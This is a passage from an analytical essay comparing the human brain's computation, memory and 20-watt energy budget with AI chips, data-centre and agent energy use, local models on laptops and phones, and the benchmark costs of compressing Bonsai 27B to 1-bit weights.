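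This objection is strong against a program that copies the brain's circuits. Byrnes replies that a programmer doesn't have to copy them. For example, where the brain represents something with a scattered set of active neurons, a computer could use a serial number. He also compares the cortex with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which has 175 billion weights. One pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex deals with language and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as many, for a roughly similar task. By Cannell's own count, the two are about equal.

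On either count, a program built very differently from the brain can do about as much language work per operation as the brain does. That supports Byrnes's view that copying the brain's circuits is unnecessary, though GPT-3 could do only a small part of what people do.

### How much memory a mind needs

The brain's power use in watts does not indicate how much memory a machine would need to match it. Carlsmith mentions Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

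The best-known measurement of how much information one synapse can store comes from Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for places where one nerve fibre had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so they should be equally strong, and they were almost the same size. Across the whole block, sizes varied about 60-fold. Because paired synapses differed so little, that range could include about 26 distinguishable sizes, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information per synapse.

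At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses could store 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes, roughly 15,000 times the size of the 8-billion-weight model on the laptop. Reading all 59 terabytes once a second at Ho and colleagues' 5 picojoules per bit would take more than 2 kilowatts. The storage estimate extends measurements from one part of a rat's brain to the whole human brain, and it describes capacity, not the amount of knowledge stored.

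Byrnes thinks the brain's knowledge takes up about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and would still contain a hundred times as many facts as any person knows, so one person's factual knowledge would take up about 1 gigabyte. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, which suggests 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, he notes that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also come to about 10 gigabytes. The brain might need so many more synapses than bits because synapses calculate as well as store, and one fact may be used in a thousand calculations.

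A commenter objected that this assumes the answer, since nobody knows whether GPT-3's kind of knowledge is enough for human-level ability. Another brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised about 9,000 books. At a megabyte each, that is 9 gigabytes, although English text compresses to perhaps an eighth of its size. In a later note, Byrnes considered 100 gigabytes instead of 10 and wrote that it made little difference to his conclusion. But it would change the hardware needed, because an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory.

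Cannell agrees that the brain probably holds much less information than its synapses could store, but he doesn't think this makes the machine smaller. A compressed model has to use all its weights for every answer, while a larger, sparser one can use only the few it needs. The brain works like the sparser model, using more memory to save energy. Searching even Byrnes's 10 gigabytes in full would take a lot of energy. He points out that an RTX 4090 could read them 100 times a second, but at 5 picojoules per bit this would take 40 watts, twice the power of the brain. He doubts that a mind has to search everything so often, since people regularly fail to recall something until a hint brings it back.

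### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measure the brain very differently in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by estimating how much information people's actions carry per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for memory champions and video-game players. The senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second, a hundred million times as much.

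The brain's output rate of 10 bits a second doesn't measure the computation needed to produce that output, so a computer that processed only 10 bits a second wouldn't necessarily be able to replace a brain. A chess move carries only about 5 bits, but choosing a good one can take billions of operations. The brain similarly has to work out which few bits of its sensory input matter before it acts.

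The finding offers some support for a small memory. A person who learned 10 bits a second without a break would take in less than 1 gigabyte in 20 years. But the rate comes from measurements of behaviour, and people may learn things about how the world looks and sounds that a typing test doesn't measure.

### The energy cost of a childhood

Once it has learned, a brain needs 20 watts to run. Over 20 years, that comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity a European household uses in a year. The brain's actual power use varies with age. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that an infant's brain takes close to half of the body's energy, compared with a fifth in an adult. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, found that the energy used per synapse stays nearly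 constant as a brain develops, so the total depends largely on how many synapses the child has at that age.

At Carlsmith's central rate, the brain would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in those 20 years. By Cannell's figures, training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about half as much. GPT-3's training data also contained far more words than any child could hear or read.

This sum leaves out evolution's contribution. A baby is born with a brain whose layout and learning rules came from hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. It is uncertain how much this matters. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is far too small to list the strength of every synapse. Evolution must therefore have supplied a recipe for learning rather than the finished knowledge. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could work out such a recipe by trial and error, but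 even a short recipe can be extremely hard to find.

Every child has to learn from the beginning, but a developer trains an AI model once and anyone with the weights can run it, so the computation needed for learning matters less for personal devices. Byrnes notes that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. He quotes an estimate that the same ratio for AI is several hundred million. If a brain-like program could learn with as little computation as a person, people could train and run powerful models on home computers, and rules aimed at large training runs would not cover those models.

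### Birds and planes

All these comparisons treat the brain as a standard for machines to meet. Kokotajlo thinks the brain's efficiency is little evidence of how hard AI is to build, and in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* he compares AI with early aviation. Inventors built planes once engines produced enough power for their weight, even though the planes couldn't steer as subtly as birds, repair their own wings or fly long distances on so little energy. A sceptic in 1900 could have cited these abilities of birds as proof that flying machines were far off. Kokotajlo suggests that computing power may matter for AI as engine power did for flight. His milestone is enough computation to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

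The comparison with aviation is a good argument against the claim that engineers must understand the brain before they can match it. It is less useful for deciding which milestone counts, because aviation's pioneers could measure an engine's power and weight, while estimates of the brain's computing rate differ by a factor of 10,000.

In comments on Cannell's essay, Kokotajlo went further and called energy efficiency as irrelevant to predicting AGI as "cheese efficiency", meaning how much cheese an AI consumes. He understood electricity to be less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so he thought a machine a thousand times less efficient than a brain would still be worth building. Cannell replied that a machine 10,000 times less efficient could not compete with human workers, and that robots would face a much tighter limit. They disagreed less than they had thought, since neither expected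 energy to delay the first AGI. Cannell expects it to run on GPUs, with more brain-like and far more efficient chips coming later.

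## Measurements of machines: energy per operation, per token and per task

Cannell and Kokotajlo argued about machines a thousand or ten thousand times less efficient than a brain. Today's chips may be that far behind the brain or already ahead of it, depending on how much computing the brain does.

NVIDIA gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, at up to 700 watts. That speed assumes *sparsity*, meaning half the weights are zero and the chip can skip them. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page. Dividing that lower speed, about 990 trillion FLOP/s, by 700 watts gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

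If a 20-watt brain computes at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, it does 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, and the H100 is about 3 times more efficient. At his central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule and is about 35 times more efficient than the H100. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the brain does 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule and is about 3,500 times more efficient.

Energy per operation also depends on the number format. For its newest accelerator, Rubin, NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits, all without sparsity. The chip reportedly draws 2,300 watts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*). NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips works out to 2,500 watts per chip, so energy per operation would be nearly the same for a whole site.

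| Chip and number format | FLOP per joule | If the brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s | If it does 10¹⁵ | If it does 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | Chip 3 times better | 35 times worse | 3,500 times worse |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | Chip 6 times better | 18 times worse | 1,800 times worse |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.7 × 10¹² | Chip 3 times better | 29 times worse | 2,900 times worse |
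| Rubin, 8-bit | 7.6 × 10¹² | Chip 15 times better | 7 times worse | 660 times worse |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹³ | Chip 30 times better | 3 times worse | 330 times worse |

Measurements in rat hippocampus suggest that a synapse stores about 5 bits. If so, the 4-bit and 8-bit rows are probably the fairer comparison. In those rows, on Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is only three to seven times as energy-efficient as Rubin.

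The table also shows that, at 16 bits, Rubin performs only about a quarter more operations per joule than the 2022 H100. Most of the rest of the recent progress came from using shorter numbers. Google's new training chip, the TPU 8t, delivers about twice the performance per watt of its predecessor, which ServeTheHome attributes partly to a careful mix of number formats. Gains from shorter numbers will run out, since going from 4 bits to 1 takes only two more halvings. Rubin's 4-bit figure is still about 300 times below the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for ordinary silicon. Shorter numbers can't close all of that gap, so the rest will take better transistors and wires.

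*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) makes a similar comparison without relying on Carlsmith. It multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey it uses fall below that range, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach its lower end. Olin-Ammentorp expects the gap to shrink and perhaps disappear over the next decade. Rubin's advertised 4-bit rate falls within the range.

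These chip figures are all peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic units never wait for data. When a chip runs a language model for one person, those units spend most of their time waiting.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

At its peak speed, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit weight takes about 80. For a single user, the chip uses each weight it reads for one multiplication and one addition, which together take 1.4 picojoules. Reading the weight therefore takes more than fifty times as much energy as the arithmetic.

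The processor has to fetch the weights from separate memory because they don't fit on the chip that does the arithmetic. SRAM, the fastest kind of memory, is on that chip, but it needs six transistors for every bit and has hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. An H100 has 50 megabytes of SRAM in its main cache, compared with 80 gigabytes in the separate memory chips packaged alongside. Even the 4-gigabyte laptop model is eighty times the size of that cache.

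Batching spreads the cost of each journey. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch:

*E* = (*m* × *b* + *k*) / *b*

Here *k* is the energy used to read each weight, which the chip spends once per batch, and *m* is the additional energy per weight for each request. With *k* at 80 picojoules and *m* at 1.4, a request processed alone uses about 81 picojoules per weight, while each request in a batch of 50 uses about 3. Larger batches save little more energy and make everyone wait longer for the next word.

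The measured saving is smaller but still very large. *Intelligence per Watt* reports a test that increased the batch from 1 request to 64 on NVIDIA's B200, the generation before Rubin. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, but the energy per query for an 8-billion-weight model fell from 6,449 joules to 548. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy per joule rose almost twentyfold.

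A laptop could at best combine requests from several programs, or from several AI agents working for the same person, but no one has systematically studied how much energy that would save.

Long answers weaken the data centre's advantage. A model stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation, called the *key-value cache*, to use in writing each new one. Users in a batch share the model's weights, but each needs a separate cache, and longer caches take up more memory, so fewer users fit in the batch. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compares tasks on B200 chips and finds that solving a hard problem takes 4,625 joules on average, 25 times as much as a chat reply. The answers are about ten times as long, and each token also uses more energy because the batches are smaller.

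The brain is efficient without any batching. Private AI also has to serve one user at a time, and today's chips do that badly.

### From a single word to a day's work

Language models use less energy per word than the human brain. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this figure with measurements of 12 language models, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used distinctly less. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.37 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion weights, or about 0.75 joules per word, an eighth of the brain's figure.

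The comparison favors the machine in some ways. While a person talks, the brain also processes vision, maintains balance and regulates the body. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of that energy because a person can't switch those functions off. That is reasonable for estimating how much energy a person's brain uses while talking, but less so for estimating how much of it goes to language. The chips in his comparison were also running batches, which lowers the energy used per token.

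Comparing whole answers gives a similar result. The brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour of thought. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, notes that the figure falls to 0.10 watt-hours if one counts only the chips doing the work and not the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling. He collected 134 estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to count the same equipment. His central value for a short chat answer is 0.34 watt-hours. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

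A person might need ten minutes to write a decent reply to such a message, and their brain would use 3.3 watt-hours in that time. The chatbot uses a tenth as much energy to write one.

#### What agents change

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), Zeke Hausfather measured eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, which he estimates used about 170 kilowatt-hours. That is around 150 watt-hours per prompt, some 600 times as much as a chat message uses. His agents used an average of 3 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as six human brains.

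| Task | Watt-hours | How long a brain runs on that energy |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Google) | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 | 1 minute |
| Answer from a model that reasons at length (Bahi) | 4.7 | 14 minutes |
| One prompt to a coding agent (Hausfather) | 150 | 7.5 hours |
| Hausfather's median coding session | 600 | 30 hours |

Of Hausfather's tokens, 96% were text that the agent had already processed, because the model goes back over the entire history of its work at every step. Only 0.4% were new text that it wrote. Other agents show the same pattern. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) finds that repeats make up 94.8% of a coding agent's tokens. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites an analysis of GitHub's coding agent, in which the median request carried 68,000 tokens of context and produced 247 tokens of output. Servers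 had saved the intermediate results for 63,000 of the context tokens, so the model had to process only 5,000 from scratch.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy it takes to reuse saved results. Hausfather assumes it takes a tenth of the energy of processing new text, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price. With other assumptions and methods, his estimate of 150 watt-hours could be anywhere from 60 to 290. Token logs can also be incomplete. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* reports that the main agent's records include only a tenth of its helpers' tokens, because they cover only each helper's last call.

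Hausfather is also a heavy user. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates energy use per token and applies it to Couch's own logs in the same way. His median session used 41 watt-hours, about as much as a brain uses in two hours and a fifteenth of Hausfather's. Bahi's database also gives 150 watt-hours for an agent's task, but that isn't an independent check because the number comes from Hausfather.

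Whether the agent uses less energy than the brain depends on how much work it replaces. If a prompt that used 150 watt-hours replaced two days of a programmer's work, the agent used less energy than the programmer's brain would have in those working hours. If it replaced half an hour of work, the brain would have used only 10 watt-hours.

Energy figures depend on what is counted for people just as much as for data centres. A programmer's body uses about 100 watts, 24 hours a day, which comes to 300 watt-hours for each hour worked in an eight-hour day. By that measure, the agent's 150 watt-hours equal the energy for only half an hour of a programmer's work. The brain compares best with machines on tasks that are quick for people and slow for machines, and worst at producing a page of fluent text, so no single ratio covers both kinds of task.

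The agent figures are discouraging for personal devices. A 20-watt device would take seven and a half hours to use 150 watt-hours, and it would get less done per joule than a data centre. *AgentStop* (2026) recorded an Apple laptop working on a programming task with a 30-billion-weight model. The graphics processor's power spiked whenever the model read new text, then settled at a lower, steadier level while the model wrote. Both phases heat the machine, and an agent repeats them many times.

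### How much local models can answer

*Intelligence per Watt*, by researchers at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI, is the largest attempt to measure what local models can do and how much energy they need. It tested more than 20 local models and 8 accelerators on about a million single-turn questions. Half of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, nearly all the rest came from a set of reasoning problems, and about 40,000 were exam-style questions.

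The researchers counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion weights for each token, even if it stored many more. GPT-OSS-120B qualified although it has 120 billion weights in total, and they ran it on a desktop Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. For exam and reasoning questions, a reply succeeded if it matched the known answer. For chat, a reply succeeded if another AI model judged it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model.

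For 88.7% of the questions, at least one of more than 20 local models succeeded. This is the study's best-known result, but matching it with one model per question would require knowing in advance which model would succeed. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on about 71% of the questions. A 4-billion-weight model, small enough to fit easily on a laptop, succeeded on about half.

Success also varied with the kind of question. The best single model matched or beat the reference on 88.9% of chat questions, but the best score on the reasoning set was much lower. About a sixth of the reasoning problems were too hard for nearly every model, and progress on them was slow. Coverage was above 93% in creative fields and only 60% in architecture and engineering.

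Progress on the easier questions was fast:

| Year | Best local model and hardware | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on a Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on an RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% |

Over the same two years, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Better models account for a factor of 3.1 and better hardware for 1.7. The study also reports an 18-fold rise in accuracy per joule over 16 months, but that trend is based largely on data-centre chips such as the A100 and H200, so it is weak evidence of how fast laptops are improving.

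#### Watts or joules

The study's main measure divides accuracy by power rather than energy, which can mislead. A device that draws a tenth of the power but takes ten times as long uses the same energy per answer, yet scores ten times higher.

A later version of the study adds a phone, whose lead over a desktop is much larger per watt than per joule. Running the same 4-billion-weight model at 4 bits, an iPhone 16 Pro scored about seven times better per watt than the M4 Max desktop. But it scored only twice as well per joule, because it took 37 seconds per question instead of 3.5. It answered 38% of the questions correctly, against 44.5% for the desktop.

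The desktop Mac, by contrast, was less efficient than data-centre chips. On identical models, with one request at a time, the B200 was 1.4 times better than the Mac per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times better per joule. A SambaNova chip was 6.5 to 7.4 times better per joule. None of these tests used batching, which is the data centre's main advantage. With 64 requests in a batch, the B200's accuracy per joule is roughly 30 times the Mac's, both for an 8-billion-weight model and for GPT-OSS-120B. That is much wider than the sixfold gap in the worked example of the chatbot question, partly because the laptop there ran a 4-bit copy while the data centre ran the 16-bit original. The measurements again leave out cooling and the rest of the server.

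The researchers nevertheless argue that local AI could save energy. They simulated a day with 80 million questions, sending the easier ones to small models on Macs and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. Total energy use fell by 64% even when the software sorting the questions was right only 80% of the time. They acknowledge that nearly all of this saving comes from smaller models rather than local hardware. A provider could run the same small models in its own data centre, with batching, and probably save more. The result is therefore a good reason not to send every question to the largest model, but it does little to support moving the work to people's homes.

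The first version of the study did not include agents. The later version adds 245 multi-step tasks, which the researchers call a sanity check because the sample is so small. On 80 command-line tasks, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 solved 37.5% on the Mac and 39.7% on eight H100s. The Mac used almost three times as much energy and took eleven times as long. Quantization had reduced the local copy's accuracy only slightly, but the tasks were short. Each used less than 2 watt-hours on the Mac, a tiny fraction of the energy used by one of Hausfather's prompts.

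The study can't show whether people could do without frontier models. Its questions come from what people asked chatbots, and it measures success against the best models of 2025. People give better models harder work, so a local model can catch up on these questions while falling behind on newer ones.

### Chips that keep the weights in place

If most of the energy goes on moving weights, the obvious remedy is to stop moving them. Engineers are trying this in several ways.

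*In-memory computing* does the arithmetic inside the memory. In the analogue version, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in the same wire add together, so the circuit can multiply and add without reading the weights out. But the chip usually has to convert the resulting current into digital form before the next step, which can use up much of the energy saved.

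*Neuromorphic chips* copy more of the brain's design. They spread memory among many small processors that stay idle until a spike arrives. This saves energy if most of the artificial neurons are silent most of the time, as neurons in the brain are. Ordinary language models don't work like that, so developers have to redesign the model as well as the chip.

Other designers build the weights into the circuit. The start-up Taalas makes a chip that can run only one model, an 8-billion-weight version of Llama. Such a chip needs no separate memory for its weights, but the owner has to replace it to get a better model.

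Less radical designs already benefit from keeping data close to where it is processed. SambaNova's chip passes results directly from one processing stage to the next instead of sending them back to memory, which helps explain its lead of up to 7.4 times over the Mac. However, it draws 500 watts. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq chips, which keep weights in fast on-chip memory, to work alongside Rubin. NVIDIA's own forecast, not a measurement, is up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt than its previous generation on models with a trillion weights.

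In these designs, fast on-chip memory holds so little that a large model has to be spread over many linked chips, as Olin-Ammentorp explains, and even Cerebras's wafer-sized processors may need external memory. A data centre can link hundreds of chips, but a phone has room for only a few. Large machines, which were already the most efficient, are therefore the first to benefit from keeping weights in place.

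In Olin-Ammentorp's survey of 170 accelerators, the largest memory was 288 gigabytes. He estimates that the brain's synapses hold 200 to 2,000 times as much. He advises designers inspired by the brain to leave more energy-efficient multiplication to the big chip companies, which are already working hard on it, and to concentrate on dense, inexpensive memory, learning within the device and avoiding conversions between analogue and digital. Devices outside data centres would benefit most if they succeeded. For anyone who expects a powerful private machine, dense memory next to the arithmetic circuits is therefore probably the most important development to watch.

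### Mortal computation

Hardware as energy-efficient as the brain might not be able to run a downloaded model. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made this argument in 2022 and called computing on such hardware *mortal computation*.

A digital chip uses enough energy to make every transistor clearly on or clearly off, so chips of the same type give the same results and can run the same file of weights. The knowledge in that file is immortal in the sense that it survives the destruction of any one machine. Hinton suggests giving this up to save energy. Analogue circuits could run at very low power, and manufacturers could make them cheaply because the units would not have to be identical. Each machine would then have to learn to work with its own irregular parts. Its weights would work only in that machine, just as one person's synapse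 strengths would be useless in another person's brain, and its knowledge would be lost if the hardware were destroyed.

Hinton expects mortal machines to pass on knowledge through something like *distillation*, a method AI developers already use to train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. This is much slower than copying a file, and some of the knowledge is usually lost.

Training would also take more energy in total, because developers could no longer train a model once and copy it. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human body, at 100 watts, uses about as much energy in 25 years as training a model with 10 billion weights. That is about 22 megawatt-hours. A million machines that each needed this much energy to learn would use 22 terawatt-hours, an eighth of the electricity that all US data centres used in 2023, by the figures in Bahi's paper. Distillation might cut this a great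 deal, but each machine would still need its own training.

Hinton's idea is a conjecture about engineering, and hardware can be partly mortal. Developers can train a model to tolerate small errors and then load it onto analogue chips that are only slightly irregular. Ordinary digital chips may also become a few hundred times more efficient, by Ho and colleagues' estimate, and anyone can copy weights between them. But if Hinton is right that the last gains in efficiency require mortal hardware, the brain is a poor guide to private AI in one respect. A machine that worked like a brain would have no file to share, so it would not raise the worry that one downloadable model can spread to millions of machines.

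## Experiments on fitting a model into a phone or laptop

To run a model, a phone or laptop needs enough memory to hold the weights and enough bandwidth to read them at a useful speed. It also has to get rid of the heat, and its battery has to last. A laptop can run for a while at 20 watts, the power the brain uses, but a phone can't.

### Heat and battery

An iPhone 17 Pro's battery holds 15.4 watt-hours. At 20 watts, it would be empty in 46 minutes. A larger phone with a 20 watt-hour battery would last an hour. Running at 20 watts all day, as a brain does, would take 31 full charges on the iPhone and 24 on the larger phone.

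Heat is a stricter limit. Phones usually have no fan, so their heat has to escape through the case. According to *How Much of Wireless Rate Can Smartphones Support in 5G Networks?* (2018), a surface above 45°C can burn skin. A phone therefore slows its chip as it warms up.

In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained a small language model on an iPhone 17 Pro for hours. Training started at about 166 tokens a second and settled at about half that speed, with most of the drop in the first few minutes. On battery, the phone averaged 4.0 to 4.2 watts above its idle power, about a fifth of what a brain uses, and a full charge lasted a little over three and a half hours. Alternating ten minutes of training with two minutes of rest got 11 or 12% less done per hour than training continuously, because the phone soon heated up again after each break.

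Answering questions also heats a phone. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-weight model for the same long essay twenty times, with a second's pause between essays. On an iPhone 16 Pro, the speed fell from 40 tokens a second to 24. A Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at about 10 tokens a second, drawing roughly 1.5 watts with its screen off.

A laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 graphics chip sustained 132 tokens a second while the chip drew 34 watts, but it drained the battery quickly. Tummalapalli and colleagues estimate that a charge would last two to three hours, though their test used 12% of the battery in about six minutes, which suggests less than one hour. They tested only one unit of each device, with one model and one prompt, so the exact speeds may differ for other units, models or prompts.

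Artificial Analysis gives phones a range of 2 to 20 watts, but these tests suggest that a phone can't sustain power near the top of that range. Even a chip at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for ordinary silicon could do only about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers with 4 watts, which only just matches Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. *Full System Architecture Modeling for Wearable Egocentric Contextual AI* (2025) puts the sustained limit for AI glasses, which rest against the face, at 1 to 2 watts.

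These limits matter little to someone who asks a phone a question now and then. Geyko and colleagues ran training on a phone continuously for an hour, and the phone recovered 95% of its lost speed within six minutes of stopping. But a phone running an agent for hours has no time to cool.

### Memory and bandwidth

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and 3.8 gigabytes at 1.125 bits. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 gigabytes of memory, but its operating system shuts down any app that uses too much of it. Geyko and colleagues found the limit by training models on longer and longer texts until the system stopped them. The largest run that the system didn't stop used 5.7 gigabytes, which puts the limit near 6 gigabytes. The weights have to share that space with the key-value cache and other working data.

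Phones are unlikely to gain much memory soon. Memory prices rose steeply in late 2025 as AI data centres bought more of the supply, a shortage that Altman also gave as a reason to keep AI in the cloud. In December 2025 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that phone and laptop makers would raise prices and cut specifications, with cheap phones going back to 4 gigabytes of memory in 2026. The most expensive phones have at least not lost memory. The Galaxy S24 Ultra that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested and the newer S26 Ultra in Artificial Analysis' tests both have 12 gigabytes. But a phone with 4 gigabytes can't hold even the 3.8-gigabyte model, so high prices mainly reduce the number of people who can run such a model on their phones.

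Bandwidth determines how fast a model that fits can run. An ordinary model reads all its weights for each token it writes, so

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The iPhone 17 Pro can read about 77 gigabytes a second from memory. Dividing that by the 3.8 gigabytes of weights gives a maximum speed of about 20 tokens a second. The 4-bit version's maximum would be below 6 tokens a second, even if it fitted into memory. Shrinking the weights therefore makes the model faster as well as helping it fit.

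Tests of an 8-billion-weight model support this. Hugging Face's *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit* reports that on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, a 4-bit version generated 14 tokens a second and a 1-bit version generated 44. The 1-bit version also used about half as much energy per token. But it processed the user's input only 8% faster, because the speed of arithmetic limits that step.

*Speculative decoding* partly gets around the bandwidth ceiling. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single reading of its weights. The answer stays the same and usually arrives sooner.

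### Bonsai 27B

In July 2026 the start-up PrismML released Bonsai 27B, which it calls the first model of its class to run on a phone. Bonsai is a compressed version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6 27B. A day later, The Next Web reported that Apple was in early talks with PrismML, though Apple did not comment (Constantin 2026, *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone*).

Four bits allow a weight to take sixteen values. In the smallest version of Bonsai, each weight can take only two, plus or minus a fixed amount. Each group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit number that sets the amount, so the average is 1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits per weight, and the whole language model takes up 3.9 gigabytes. A second version, called ternary, also allows zero. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the shared number brings the average to 1.71 bits per weight, or 5.9 gigabytes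 in total. But current software stores each choice in 2 bits, so the ternary version needs 7.2 gigabytes and doesn't fit into an iPhone app, as PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf* acknowledges.

squ0sh's *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*, a copy of PrismML's documentation for the 1-bit version, reports a speed of 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, or 10.8 over a long run. That is a little over half the maximum speed that memory bandwidth allows. PrismML attributes the drop over long runs to heat, but other overheads must also limit speed. On a laptop with Apple's M4 Pro chip, the ternary version reads almost twice as many bytes per token as the 1-bit version but runs only about 30% slower. Speculative decoding makes the 1-bit model 1.37 times faster on an H100, but PrismML leaves it off by default on Apple devices because it has no net benefit there yet.

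The phone generated 672 tokens for each 1% of its battery, so a full charge would produce about 67,000 tokens over an hour and three-quarters. If the battery holds about 20 watt-hours, the phone was drawing 11 or 12 watts, nearly three times what Geyko and colleagues measured on the smaller iPhone 17 Pro. The larger phone may shed heat better, and the two workloads were different. PrismML calls its phone energy figures approximate, so Geyko and colleagues' full-length battery tests are the better guide to sustained power.

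PrismML advertises that Bonsai can work with 262,000 tokens of text at once, but that would take more memory than a phone allows an app to use. The model needs 5.9 gigabytes with 4,000 tokens of context, which is right at the limit. Compressing the key-value cache to 4 bits makes room for more context, but 100,000 tokens would still bring the total to about 6.8 gigabytes. The full 262,000 would bring it to about 9.4 gigabytes, which a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could handle.

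#### What the compression costs

PrismML tested the original and both compressed versions on 15 benchmarks, letting the models reason at length before answering. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* reports the scores by skill:

| Skill | Original (54 GB) | Ternary (5.9 GB) | 1-bit (3.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
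| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Understanding images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The ternary version keeps 94.6% of the original's average score, and the 1-bit version keeps 89.5%. These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because the 1-bit version has 60% more errors than the original, getting 24% wrong instead of 15%.

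Tool-calling scores fall by 6 points in the ternary version and 14 in the 1-bit phone version. PrismML's claim that tool calling "stays within a few points of full precision" is therefore generous for the ternary version and wrong for the phone version. The largest drop is on τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service requests that take many steps. The 1-bit version fails 39% of these tasks, compared with 17% for the original model. Maths scores barely fall, so someone who tried a few maths problems could easily miss the damage. PrismML acknowledges that neither version is yet strong at long coding jobs, in which an agent edits many files and fixes its own mistakes.

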